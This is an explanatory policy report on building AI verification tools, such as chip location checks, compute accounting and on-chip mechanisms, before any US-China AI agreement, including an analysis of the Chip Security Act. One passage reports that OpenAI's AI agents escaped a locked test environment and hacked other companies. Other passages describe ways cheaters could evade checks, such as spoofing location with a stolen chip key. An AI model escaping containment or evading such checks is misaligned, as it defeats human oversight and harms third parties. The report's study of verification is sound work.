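# Should AI Verification Tools Be Built Before There Is an Agreement to Verify?

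## What would be built, and what does it mean to build it before an agreement?

AI verification means checking, with evidence a rival would accept, that a state or company is keeping to an agreed rule about artificial intelligence. Arms control treaty partners have long done this by inspecting each other's weapons sites. Any device, procedure or institution that supplies such evidence is a verification mechanism. Most proposals for AI focus on the specialised chips that train and run large models, because developers need them and only a few companies make them. No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a country may train, so there is nothing to verify. Researchers are designing the tools anyway, and some want governments to start building them now, while others think that would do harm.

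Governments would want such tools because the other side might cheat. If the United States and China both promised to train no model above a certain size, each would lose ground if it kept the promise while the other secretly broke it. A government that cannot tell whether its rival is complying has good reason to refuse the deal, or to sign it and cheat as insurance. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect states to be much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify. Theory and the record of other treaties support this, but it has not yet been tested with an AI agreement. Ideally, they add, verification would detect cheating before the cheater gained any meaningful advantage.

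But states fear that disclosure would expose weak points in their industrial and military systems, and companies fear losing their technical lead, as Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification*. So the evidence has to convince a rival without revealing a model's code, training data or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Verification might also be unnecessary, at least for a while, if export controls and tight security preserved the American lead, because Washington could then govern the most advanced AI through domestic law, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) allow in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

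### Three rules and the evidence they need

The simplest rule to state is a cap on the amount of computation any training run may use. Computation is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps. Wasil and colleagues put the largest runs of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP. To check a cap, a verifier needs to know where the chips are and then show that too little of their time is unexplained for a forbidden run to have taken place. Scher and Thiergart call the second step compute accounting. N chips that each perform up to r operations a second can do at most N × r × T operations in T seconds. From this the verifier subtracts V, the work that the owner has declared and the verifier has confirmed. If the remainder, N × r × T − V, is smaller than the cap, the unexplained work cannot include a forbidden run.

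For illustration, 10,000 chips at 10^15 operations a second could do about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in a 30-day month. Under a cap of 10^25, the owner would have to get a little over 60% of that capacity confirmed. Unconfirmed capacity also adds up over time and across sites, since distributed training lets separate clusters work as one. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. Undeclared chips are left out of the sum entirely, which is why locating chips comes first.

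A second kind of rule would reserve a cluster for inference, which means running finished models. The owner's word counts for little here, because most chips that can run a model can also train one. But chips that train a model together must keep exchanging large updates to it, called gradients, while a model that answers questions in text sends out little more than the text. Scher and Thiergart would therefore limit the cabling, so that a group of, say, 128 chips would have fast links inside it but an outside connection too slow to exchange gradients. Inspectors could confirm this by inspecting and monitoring the hardware, without seeing any code. Progress in distributed training may weaken this check by lowering the bandwidth a cheat needs. Buying chips specialised for inference would not settle the matter either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart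 wrote the paper, notes in its *Summary* of it that a determined state might manage to train on those chips too.

Finally, states might agree that developers may deploy only models that have passed certain tests. A developer could cheat by submitting a weak model for testing and releasing a stronger one. Verifiers could catch this with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that runs only approved code and hides its contents from outsiders. The chip would take a fingerprint of the model's code and weights during the test and another in deployment, and the two would have to match. A match would show that the model is the same but not that the test was any good, and Scher and Thiergart consider the science of such tests immature. They also doubt that today's chips could withstand a well-resourced state trying to break the seal.

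### Observing, proving, restricting

The tools behind these checks do quite different things to the chips they touch.

| Tool | How it works | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection | People visit a data centre, count chips and install cameras | Observes |
| Ping-based location verification | A trusted server times a signal to the chip and back, which bounds the chip's distance | Observes |
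| Network tap | A device copies the traffic passing between machines in a data centre | Observes |
| Attestation | The chip signs a statement about its identity and configuration, using a key stored inside it | Proves |
| Recomputation | A verifier re-runs a sample of declared computations and compares the results | Proves |
| Offline licensing | The chip works only while it holds a valid signed licence, which someone must renew | Restricts |
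| Remote disabling | Someone stops or limits the chip from afar after its sale; critics call this a kill switch | Restricts |

Several of these can be on-chip mechanisms (also called hardware-enabled mechanisms), which are security functions in an AI chip or its firmware that report on, prove or restrict what the chip does.

The location check uses the simplest physics. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow network can make the chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. However, anyone who extracted the chip's private key could have another machine answer in its place, and Scher and Thiergart regard protecting the key as the main security problem.

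The last column of the table matters most for the disputes that follow, though its distinctions are not perfectly sharp. A location check only observes, unless a chip's licence depends on passing it. The cabling limit for inference clusters restricts what chips can do, but nobody can tighten it from another country. Critics worry most about tools that let a distant party change what a chip can do after selling it. None of the three rules above depends on such tools. Scher and Thiergart do not cover enforcement, and their checks rely on observation, proof and fixed physical limits.

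### Who holds the controls

The same device can be harmless or threatening depending on who runs it. If the chip's owner runs the location check, perhaps a cloud company or a neocloud (a company whose main business is renting out AI chips), a rival government has little reason to believe the results. If the chipmaker runs the servers and holds the keys, the results are more credible to outsiders, but every customer depends on the maker. An exporting state could also order the maker to hand over the records or act on them. Under joint control, neither party could operate or change the mechanism without the other's consent.

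Wasil and colleagues sort their ten methods by whose consent each needs, which helps explain why hardware methods cause the most trouble. Satellite images, customs data and energy monitoring need nobody's permission, and states already use them for other purposes. Inspectors need the consent of the country they visit. Hardware methods need rules that chipmakers follow, and a state where the leading chipmakers are based could impose such rules alone. It could then place a mechanism in a rival's data centres before the two states had agreed on anything.

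Harack describes how joint control might work. A state runs its computations on its own machines, which produce cryptographic commitments, short codes that identify the data without revealing it. The state later brings the data to a highly secure data centre that both sides oversee. Software there confirms that the data matches the commitments, runs the agreed tests and releases only the results. Both sides can examine all of the software's code beforehand, but they can't examine a human inspector as thoroughly. A proposed programmable on-chip mechanism called flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) would also act as a trusted third party. Neither this kind of data centre nor flexHEG exists in a form that the great powers could rely on.

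### Four stages of building ahead

"Building before an agreement" covers four separate steps, and people who seem to disagree about the whole idea often disagree about only one or two of them.

- **Research** produces designs, prototypes and attempts to break them. Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the approaches they survey need years of it.
- **Pilots** try a mechanism out between willing parties. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has run one with the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. According to Harack, it showed that organisations could inspect a piece of code together and then run it on each other's private data without exposing the data.
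- **Installation** puts the mechanism into chips and data centres in everyday use.
- **Switching on** means that the mechanism starts to collect evidence about somebody, or to restrict them.

Hardware can be installed years before it is switched on. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already support confidential computing, the commercial version of the sealed environment described above. The industry added it for business reasons. Harack thinks it could support verification of ordinary commercial models today, though he would not trust it against the United States or China.

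Most of the disagreement is about installing the tools and switching them on. Unlike a laboratory prototype, a mechanism inside a rival's data centre can affect the rival's chips, so the rival has to rely on the restraint of whoever controls it. The rival may also be unable to tell a dormant mechanism from an active one, so a promise to leave it switched off until there is a treaty would need verifying too.

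Calls to "start early" do not always separate developing tools from using them. Scher and Thiergart's list of things to begin early includes flexHEG, jointly trusted data centres and inference-only chips, which are development projects. It also includes tracking existing AI chips and their supply chain, which means monitoring equipment that other people own. A reader could reasonably support the development projects and oppose the tracking. Installation also does not have to wait for arms control. The Chip Security Act, which US legislators introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to report their location to help enforce export controls.

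Critics of early building raise four risks. A state that can disable chips remotely could threaten to do so to coerce others in unrelated disputes. Governments could use a tool built for checking an agreement to conduct surveillance or enforce export controls. Rivals and buyers could see early installation as hostile and trust both the chips and the talks less. And a flawed design could stay in use because replacing it had become too costly.

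### The talks in early December 2026

After President Trump visited China in May, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed a formal exchange with the United States on AI governance (SCMP, 2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he presented this as a channel for communication and that the American side kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

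When President Xi visited the White House later that month, the two governments announced the dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) compares their statements, which match almost word for word, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. By mid-November the channel was still not working, and the two sides relied on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters reporting relayed by VOA (2026).

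Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI and to launch no major operation without a person taking part (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems. Neither rules nor a way of checking them had appeared, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz). The tools in the table above would probably help little here, because counting chips or re-running computations would not reveal whether an officer in the chain of command truly approved a strike.

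Model testing comes closer to verification. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, but sharing methods would not let either country check the other's models. Trump warned during the Shenzhen visit that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

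Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in a few days, at the G20 summit in Miami. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said Washington was open to making "a deal of some kind" with Beijing, but he did not tie this to AI, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Britain takes over the G20 presidency in Miami, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to secure an international AI safety pact at the leaders' summit in Manchester next November. Few people know what form the pact would take, and Britain will probably begin with private talks, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which cites Politico.

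## What is gained by starting before there is an agreement?

If Britain gets its AI safety pact at the Manchester summit next November, it will have had about eleven months to work out how to verify it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think that governments could learn to verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years, with a serious effort. Much of the case for starting early is that the tools could take years to develop, while a chance to use them might come suddenly. Supporters also argue that better tools would let states accept deals they now have to refuse, and that the ability to slow AI down is worth having even if nobody ever uses it.

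### The tools may take longer than the chance lasts

Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme covering a small number of key data centres might take about one year. More robust systems covering more chips would need one to three years of intense work. The time depends heavily on the kind of tool. Devices outside the chip, such as network taps, might need as little as several months of focused effort, because manufacturers can make them with older processes and the two sides can inspect them or build them together. A new on-chip mechanism would take several years, because companies such as Nvidia or Huawei would probably have to design it into their chips and then sell enough of the new chips to make up a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware. Money could speed up the design but would do less to speed up the replacement of old chips.

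These figures are expert judgements about systems that nobody has built. Harack and colleagues tried to be cautious, for example by assuming that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. But they say it is unclear whether two rivals can build a data centre that both trust, or how long that would take. The estimates also count time only from when governments decide to make the effort.

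Preparation would help with some agreements much more than others. Harack and colleagues compare what states could verify today with what they could verify after five years of serious work:

| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
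| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Starting early helps most with the measures in the fourth row, which include caps on training and rules on which models developers may deploy. States that only want to pool money or share research on risks can do so now. Preparation would add little to the verification of AI weapons.

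Earlier treaties also took a lot of technical groundwork. Scientists worked on nuclear verification at scale for many years before the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. States did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved verification, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Harack and colleagues expect states to demand more certainty about AI because its strategic value may be very high.

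The other half of the argument is that the political chance for an agreement may be short. In a 2026 book, the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. Engineers can't plan around such events. An accident could have a similar effect, and there was a partial example in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and has long favoured fast development, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace itself to give society time to adapt. Eight weeks after the disclosure, worry about catastrophic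 risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next Trump-Xi meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

Eight weeks is much shorter than any of the lead times above. Still, this is weak evidence that missing tools held anyone back, because the two governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, and neither is known to have proposed a limit on AI that would have needed checking.

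### What governments could do now

Most of the near-term work that Harack and colleagues recommend is modest. They want researchers to find out whether the sealed environments in today's chips could withstand a very sophisticated attacker, to build network devices that record traffic in a form a rival would trust, and to plan a jointly run data centre. They suggest that governments pay outsiders to find flaws in proposed designs, support open standards, and let academics from rival countries discuss the technical problems. They also want each government to develop its own tests for AI models and keep some of them secret, so that developers can't train their models to pass.

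Some steps get harder with delay. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centres away from advanced weapons and the factories that make them. If they share a site, a military may later have to choose between refusing inspectors and revealing its weapons. A government can avoid this cheaply when it chooses a site, but moving a finished data centre is expensive. The precaution also doesn't require adding anything to the chips.

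Harack and colleagues also advise states to track AI chips, and consider this useful even if each state keeps the information to itself for now.

The lead-time argument is strongest for new on-chip mechanisms, because they take the longest to spread. It is much weaker for installing network taps early, because a government could finish and test a tap, leave it in a laboratory, and still hope to have it in a few important data centres within a year of an agreement. So a state that accepted all the estimates above could fund the research and still have little reason to install anything yet, unless it thought a deal would need new chips.

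### Less revealing checks could make more deals possible

Verification tools can also change what states are willing to sign. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should often be able to save money by agreeing to roughly the balance of power they would have reached anyway. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals often don't agree because they refuse inspections, which may reveal too much. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but a state can show that it is complying by letting inspectors in.

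In their model, state A monitors state B, which might secretly arm. In each period, B's attempt succeeds with probability λ, and A detects a failed attempt with probability τ. Trying costs B an amount k. If it works, B is better off by G than it would be if A caught and punished it. S is the value that the deal saves compared with having no deal, which is the most A can offer B for complying, and δ is the weight that both sides give to the next period. B has no reason to cheat secretly if

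δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is what B stands to lose, weighted by the chance that its cheating is exposed, either because A detects it or because B succeeds and the new weapons become known. The right side is what B expects to gain by cheating, minus the cost. The inequality sets a minimum for τ, the chance of detection. That minimum rises if B can arm faster or if the new weapons would shift the balance of power further. For AI, this suggests that a rule against training runs that could quickly produce a large advantage would need very reliable detection.

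There is also a maximum level of openness that B will accept, because the more B opens up, the more A learns about B's weak points. Past that level, A would do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal can satisfy both states.

Suppose a deal needs a 60% chance of detection in each period, but today's inspections reveal so much that B will accept only enough of them for a 40% chance, so no deal is possible. If engineers found a way to check the same facts while revealing less, B might accept checks that gave a 75% chance. Any level between 60% and 75% would then work, even if the two states trusted each other no more than before. If better monitoring from outside, for example by satellite, reached 60% without B's cooperation, the two sides could sign without any inspections.

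Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several historical cases:

- Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have needed inspections.
- Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.
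- The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which included inspections, once they saw the danger of revealing secrets as mild. In an earlier round of talks they had seen it as severe.

The cases support the idea that the trade-off matters, but they are weaker evidence that new technology can relax it. In the INF talks, the two sides' perception of the danger changed, and that can happen for political reasons too.

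Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, doubts that better tools always help. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he points out that software good enough to detect a forbidden training run could also be used to work out a laboratory's schedule or a country's computing capacity from data that looks harmless. A state that hands over records today also has to worry about what a rival could infer from them with future systems. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis makes detection easier at each level of access but may also reduce the access B will accept. Which effect is larger depends on how well the tool separates evidence of compliance from everything else, and nobody has shown that this separation would hold against a determined state.

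Daley also worries that the question of how much checking is enough has no technical answer. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgements. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Daley expects opponents of an AI deal to treat every conceivable way of cheating as proof that nobody could verify the deal, as opponents of the test ban did.

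He still wants to start early, with agencies, laboratories, chipmakers and independent scientists testing together what candidate tools can detect and what they leak before negotiators settle into their positions. The exercises could begin unofficially or in parallel in each country. If good test results already existed, politicians would find it harder to invent an engineering objection at the last minute. The estimates of building time leave out this benefit, which doesn't require anyone to install anything in a rival's data centre.

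### Paying for an option

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the hacking, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon more than 1,200. The signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until no one can control the results. Society may then need more time, they argue, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They want the US government to support international work on the tools and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

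The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now. The Decoder described their request as one for the ability to brake if necessary, and noted that they disagree with one another. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks so many people could sign because the letter does not commit them to a particular view of the dangers or a date for acting on them. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed, wants to build the capacity for verifiable international coordination and added, "Maybe we never need to use it." He thinks the work is urgent because many experts consider a very rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI plausible within two years.

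The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. So people with inside knowledge take the problem seriously. The letter was also easy to support, because the companies give up nothing until somebody uses the tools. According to a rough count quoted by thezvi, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of the Google and DeepMind staff counted.

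Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signatories may have had the political climate in mind. The letter names no mechanism, so one signatory could want only more research while another wants every new AI chip to report its location. The letter is good evidence that many people in the industry want to prepare, but it is little evidence of whether they want governments to install anything before an agreement.

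Two companies that develop verification tools, Amodo and Lucid Computing, make a similar argument in more technical terms. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (Amodo, 2026) describes the work of both companies, which are already testing equipment on racks of Nvidia chips. They want developers to be able to prove claims about their AI, for example that a cluster runs only finished models, so that governments can choose later which claims to require. Amodo favours having many designs available over settling on one plan. Both companies stand to benefit if governments reach an agreement.

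While verification tools stay in the laboratory, building them early is like buying an option. Someone who buys the right to purchase a house next year loses only the fee if they change their mind. Early building is easy to justify on those terms, since even a small chance of needing the tools could justify a modest cost. The comparison fails once the tools are deployed, because a rival can't ignore a mechanism inside its own chips.

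Another difficulty is that nobody knows yet which rule a future agreement would contain. Amodo says that some tools suit several rules while others suit only one, and the company has asked governments and AI developers which claims matter most. Without an answer, it makes sense to build general tools, because they are more likely to fit whatever the negotiators decide. But general tools are probably also easier to repurpose, which makes building them early riskier.

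### Readiness may go unused

Better tools will not help if one state doesn't want a deal. Daley argues that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. If the leading country expects its lead in AI to bring a lasting and decisive advantage, it has little reason to join even a scheme that only requires declaring large training runs, because the warning would help the country behind. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the same point about arms control generally, that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before it is worth asking how to enforce one.

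Coe and Vaynman are more optimistic about this, at least in theory. In their model, if monitoring revealed no secrets, the two states would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. An arms race always wastes something, so the states can divide the savings in a way that leaves both better off. The disagreement with Daley is over whether the country behind in AI could offer the leader enough to make up for a lost lead. The model assumes that it could, because the two states can divide whatever they are disputing in any proportion. It is harder to see what China could offer an American government that expected to win outright, or what the United States could offer a Chinese government that expected the same. If neither side expects a lead to last, there is more room for a bargain.

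The best-documented warning about unused tools is the Trilateral Initiative. The Acronym Institute records that the Russian atomic energy minister, the US energy secretary and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) launched it on 17 September 1996. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin had promised to let the agency verify nuclear material that their countries had removed from weapons programmes. According to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*, the material would be monitored indefinitely, and neither country could take it back for weapons. But much of it was still in classified forms, and the IAEA's normal methods would have shown inspectors how the weapons worked.

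The three parties had to solve much the same problem that AI verification now faces, and they made real progress. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes their approach, in which instruments would measure the plutonium behind an information barrier that would hide the readings and show inspectors only whether the material had passed. Its writers came from two American weapons laboratories, the IAEA and two Russian institutes.

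The initiative also had diplomatic support. In 2000, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty called on the parties to "complete and implement" it, as Shea noted in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001). The American and Russian ministers met the head of the IAEA in Vienna in September 2001 to review progress (IAEA, 2001). The work ended the following year, and neither country ever used the equipment.

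The dates support starting early, although sceptics can fairly point out that good engineering did not produce an agreement. The engineers began after the presidents had made their promises and were still developing the equipment five years later, after both presidents had left office. If the instruments had been ready in 1996, Clinton and Yeltsin might have used them.

The sceptical reading is still somewhat stronger, because their successors had a joint design in hand and let the work lapse.

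Nuclear test monitoring is a more encouraging precedent. Amodo points to Project Vela, a US research programme on detecting nuclear explosions. An international Group of Scientific Experts then spent two decades developing and testing ideas that were later used in the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, though Daley notes that the group worked within an established arms control framework.

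### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the gains and risks interact. The numbers are invented for illustration, and the units are arbitrary. Let p be the chance that a political opening comes, and let q1 and q0 be the chances that states then reach a verifiable deal with and without preparation. B is the benefit of a deal, C the cost of preparing, m the chance that someone misuses the tools and H the harm this would do. Finally, d is the part of p that early building destroys by making rivals more distrustful. The net value of preparing is then

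[(p − d)q1 − p × q0]B − C − mH

Suppose an opening has a 20% chance of coming, and preparation raises the chance of a deal in it from 20% to 60%. Let B be 100, C 1, m 0.3 and H 10. If distrust caused by preparation lowers the chance of an opening by 5 percentage points, to 15%, the net value is (0.15 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.2) × 100 − 1 − 3 = 1. If it lowers the chance by 10 points, the net value is −2. The break-even point is a drop of about 6.7 points, or a third of the original chance. With a larger drop, preparation would do net harm even though it triples the chance of a deal in any given opening.

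Research that stays in the laboratory is easier to justify. If it provokes no distrust and nobody misuses it, d and m are both zero, and the research is worth doing once it raises the chance of a deal from 20% to just over 25%.

The calculation treats the harm from misuse as a tenth of the benefit of a deal, but a state that disabled a rival's chips in a crisis might do far more damage. It also ignores timing, even though tools finished after the chance for a deal has passed can't help secure it. And joint testing of the kind Daley wants could build trust between rivals, which would make d negative.

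## Can location checks be turned to export enforcement and surveillance?

The calculation above used an invented figure for the chance that someone misuses verification tools. Location checks offer some real evidence about that chance, because the United States is close to requiring them for exported AI chips to stop smuggling. Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but the nonprofit C4ADS (2026) found that they still arrive by routes including university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia. Export enforcement will therefore probably be the first large-scale use of a tool that researchers also want for arms control. It is less clear what else the data could reveal, and whether it would help anyone verify an AI agreement later.

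### How a ping bounds distance

Ping-based location verification takes three steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with the private key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and uses the matching public key to confirm that the right chip signed. Because the number is new each time, nobody can save an old reply and use it again.

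A chip can be no farther from a server than a signal can travel in half the time the server waits for its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply after 8 milliseconds, the signal had at most 4 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within about 800 kilometres. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a valid reply from there would take at least about 45 milliseconds.

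A state might use radio links, which are faster than fibre, so a cautious verifier would assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. A reply after 8 milliseconds would then mean the chip could be up to 1,200 kilometres away. This still rules out Beijing, because the fastest possible reply from there would take 30 milliseconds.

In practice, cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay and the chip takes time to sign its reply. If a chip is 300 kilometres from the server, the signal might take 3 milliseconds to travel there and back, and everything else might add another 5. The reply would then show only that the chip was within 800 kilometres. The chip's owner could also add delay deliberately, but an article in the Washington Examiner points out that this enlarges the area where the chip might be, which is itself suspicious. A slow reply therefore can't show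 whether the chip is in the wrong country or just has a bad connection.

Using several servers narrows the area, since the chip must lie within range of all of them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes systems with a dozen or more servers and puts their median accuracy at about 60 miles, or just under 100 kilometres. The foundation, which supports mandatory checks, considers this enough for near-perfect accuracy at the level of countries. But a median means that half of the estimates are worse. That hardly matters in Singapore, which is about 2,000 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. It could matter in Hanoi, which is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. Good accuracy around the world would take fewer than 500 servers, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

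A regulator who only wants to keep chips out of China could check that a chip is outside the country without finding its position. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal needs about 13 milliseconds to go from Singapore to Hainan and back. A server in Singapore could record any chip that replies faster as "not in China" and delete the timing. The regulator would then learn very little about where in Southeast Asia the chip was.

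The location check needs little new technology. Recent Nvidia chips can already sign statements about their identity, and researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A former Intel firmware engineer told AI Frontiers that he did not think the necessary update would be much work for Nvidia.

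The private key is still the weak point, since a decoy machine with a stolen key would pass every check. Ordinary smugglers may find key extraction too much trouble, but a state hiding a forbidden training run would have far more reason to try. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by measurable hardware features instead of by a key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests.

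### What the check misses

A chip can respond to a location check only if it has power and a network connection. Delay-based checks give little information about chips in transit or in warehouses, as Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Chips in data centres with no outside connection can't respond either. So a missing response may mean that someone has smuggled the chip, but it may also mean that the chip is broken or still in its box.

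Avellar suggests using pings first, then sending inspectors or asking for a video tour if something looks wrong. Inspections are expensive, and a host could use AI to fake a video feed. But Avellar thinks a check that can be evaded is still useful against smugglers if it makes smuggling more costly.

A location check can't identify the chip's user either. Some Chinese companies rent computing power from foreign data centres that have Nvidia chips, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. If a Chinese developer rented a cluster in Malaysia to train a model, the check would correctly place every chip in Malaysia. The signed reply would also be the same whether the chip was training a forbidden model, answering customers' questions or doing nothing.

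### The Chip Security Act

Members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025. The original text, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. It would also have required licence holders to tell the department promptly about credible signs that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with.

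The drafters soon loosened these requirements. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee accepted periodic on-site audits and company certifications as security mechanisms. By late August, an amendment before the House Rules Committee (2025) gave the department a year instead of 180 days. On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill by 42 votes to 0, according to the *Chip Security Act* page on The Lobby, a bill tracker.

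*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the original bill with the committee's version. Rehman is a blogger who claims no legal expertise, but the post quotes the main provisions.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main requirement | Location verification on every covered chip before export | A mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted the chip |
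| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Adding further mechanisms | Commerce must do so within two years of the study, if it finds suitable ones | Commerce may do so within two years of the study |
| Record of each chip's location and user | Optional | Optional |

If the bill became law this month, the main requirement would be due by December 2027. Commerce could finish its study as late as December 2028 and impose further mechanisms as late as December 2030. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines.

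Under the March version, Commerce could choose pings or settle for audits. Rehman objects that the bill describes the audits as "periodic" and doesn't require inspectors to come unannounced. A smuggler who knew the date could bring the missing chips back for the day, or borrow others. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. The office expects the extra work to take ten full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031. That is a small staff for a worldwide system, so companies would probably do most of the checking.

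Supporters then attached the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, carried a report that Senate leaders would include it. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November it was in the Senate's version, along with two other bills on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed for the final package, as Eastland reported for Bloomberg.

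Congress had not published the final text at that point. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that negotiators had made minimal changes and might release the text within days. The White House could still press for changes before then, and both chambers have to vote.

### Few limits on the data

The original bill let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip sent abroad, and require licence holders to supply the details. It set no limit on how long Commerce could keep the record or which other agencies could use it. Its one privacy provision, a requirement to "prioritize confidentiality", applied only to mechanisms that Commerce added later.

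The list of possible additions was also broad. Commerce had to study ways to verify what chips were computing and to change how smuggled chips worked. It could also consider mechanisms for any national security or foreign policy objective the secretary thought appropriate. That wording would cover checking compliance with an AI agreement, but also spying on a foreign company or pressuring a foreign government.

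A later text of the bill offers more protection on one point. Nobody may interpret the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing means limiting a chip to certain places). This prevents Commerce from claiming that the Act requires a kill switch, but it doesn't stop a chipmaker from adding one voluntarily or Congress from requiring one in another law. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, therefore overstates the clause when it writes in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The clause also covers only what a mechanism does to a chip, not what officials may do with the location records.

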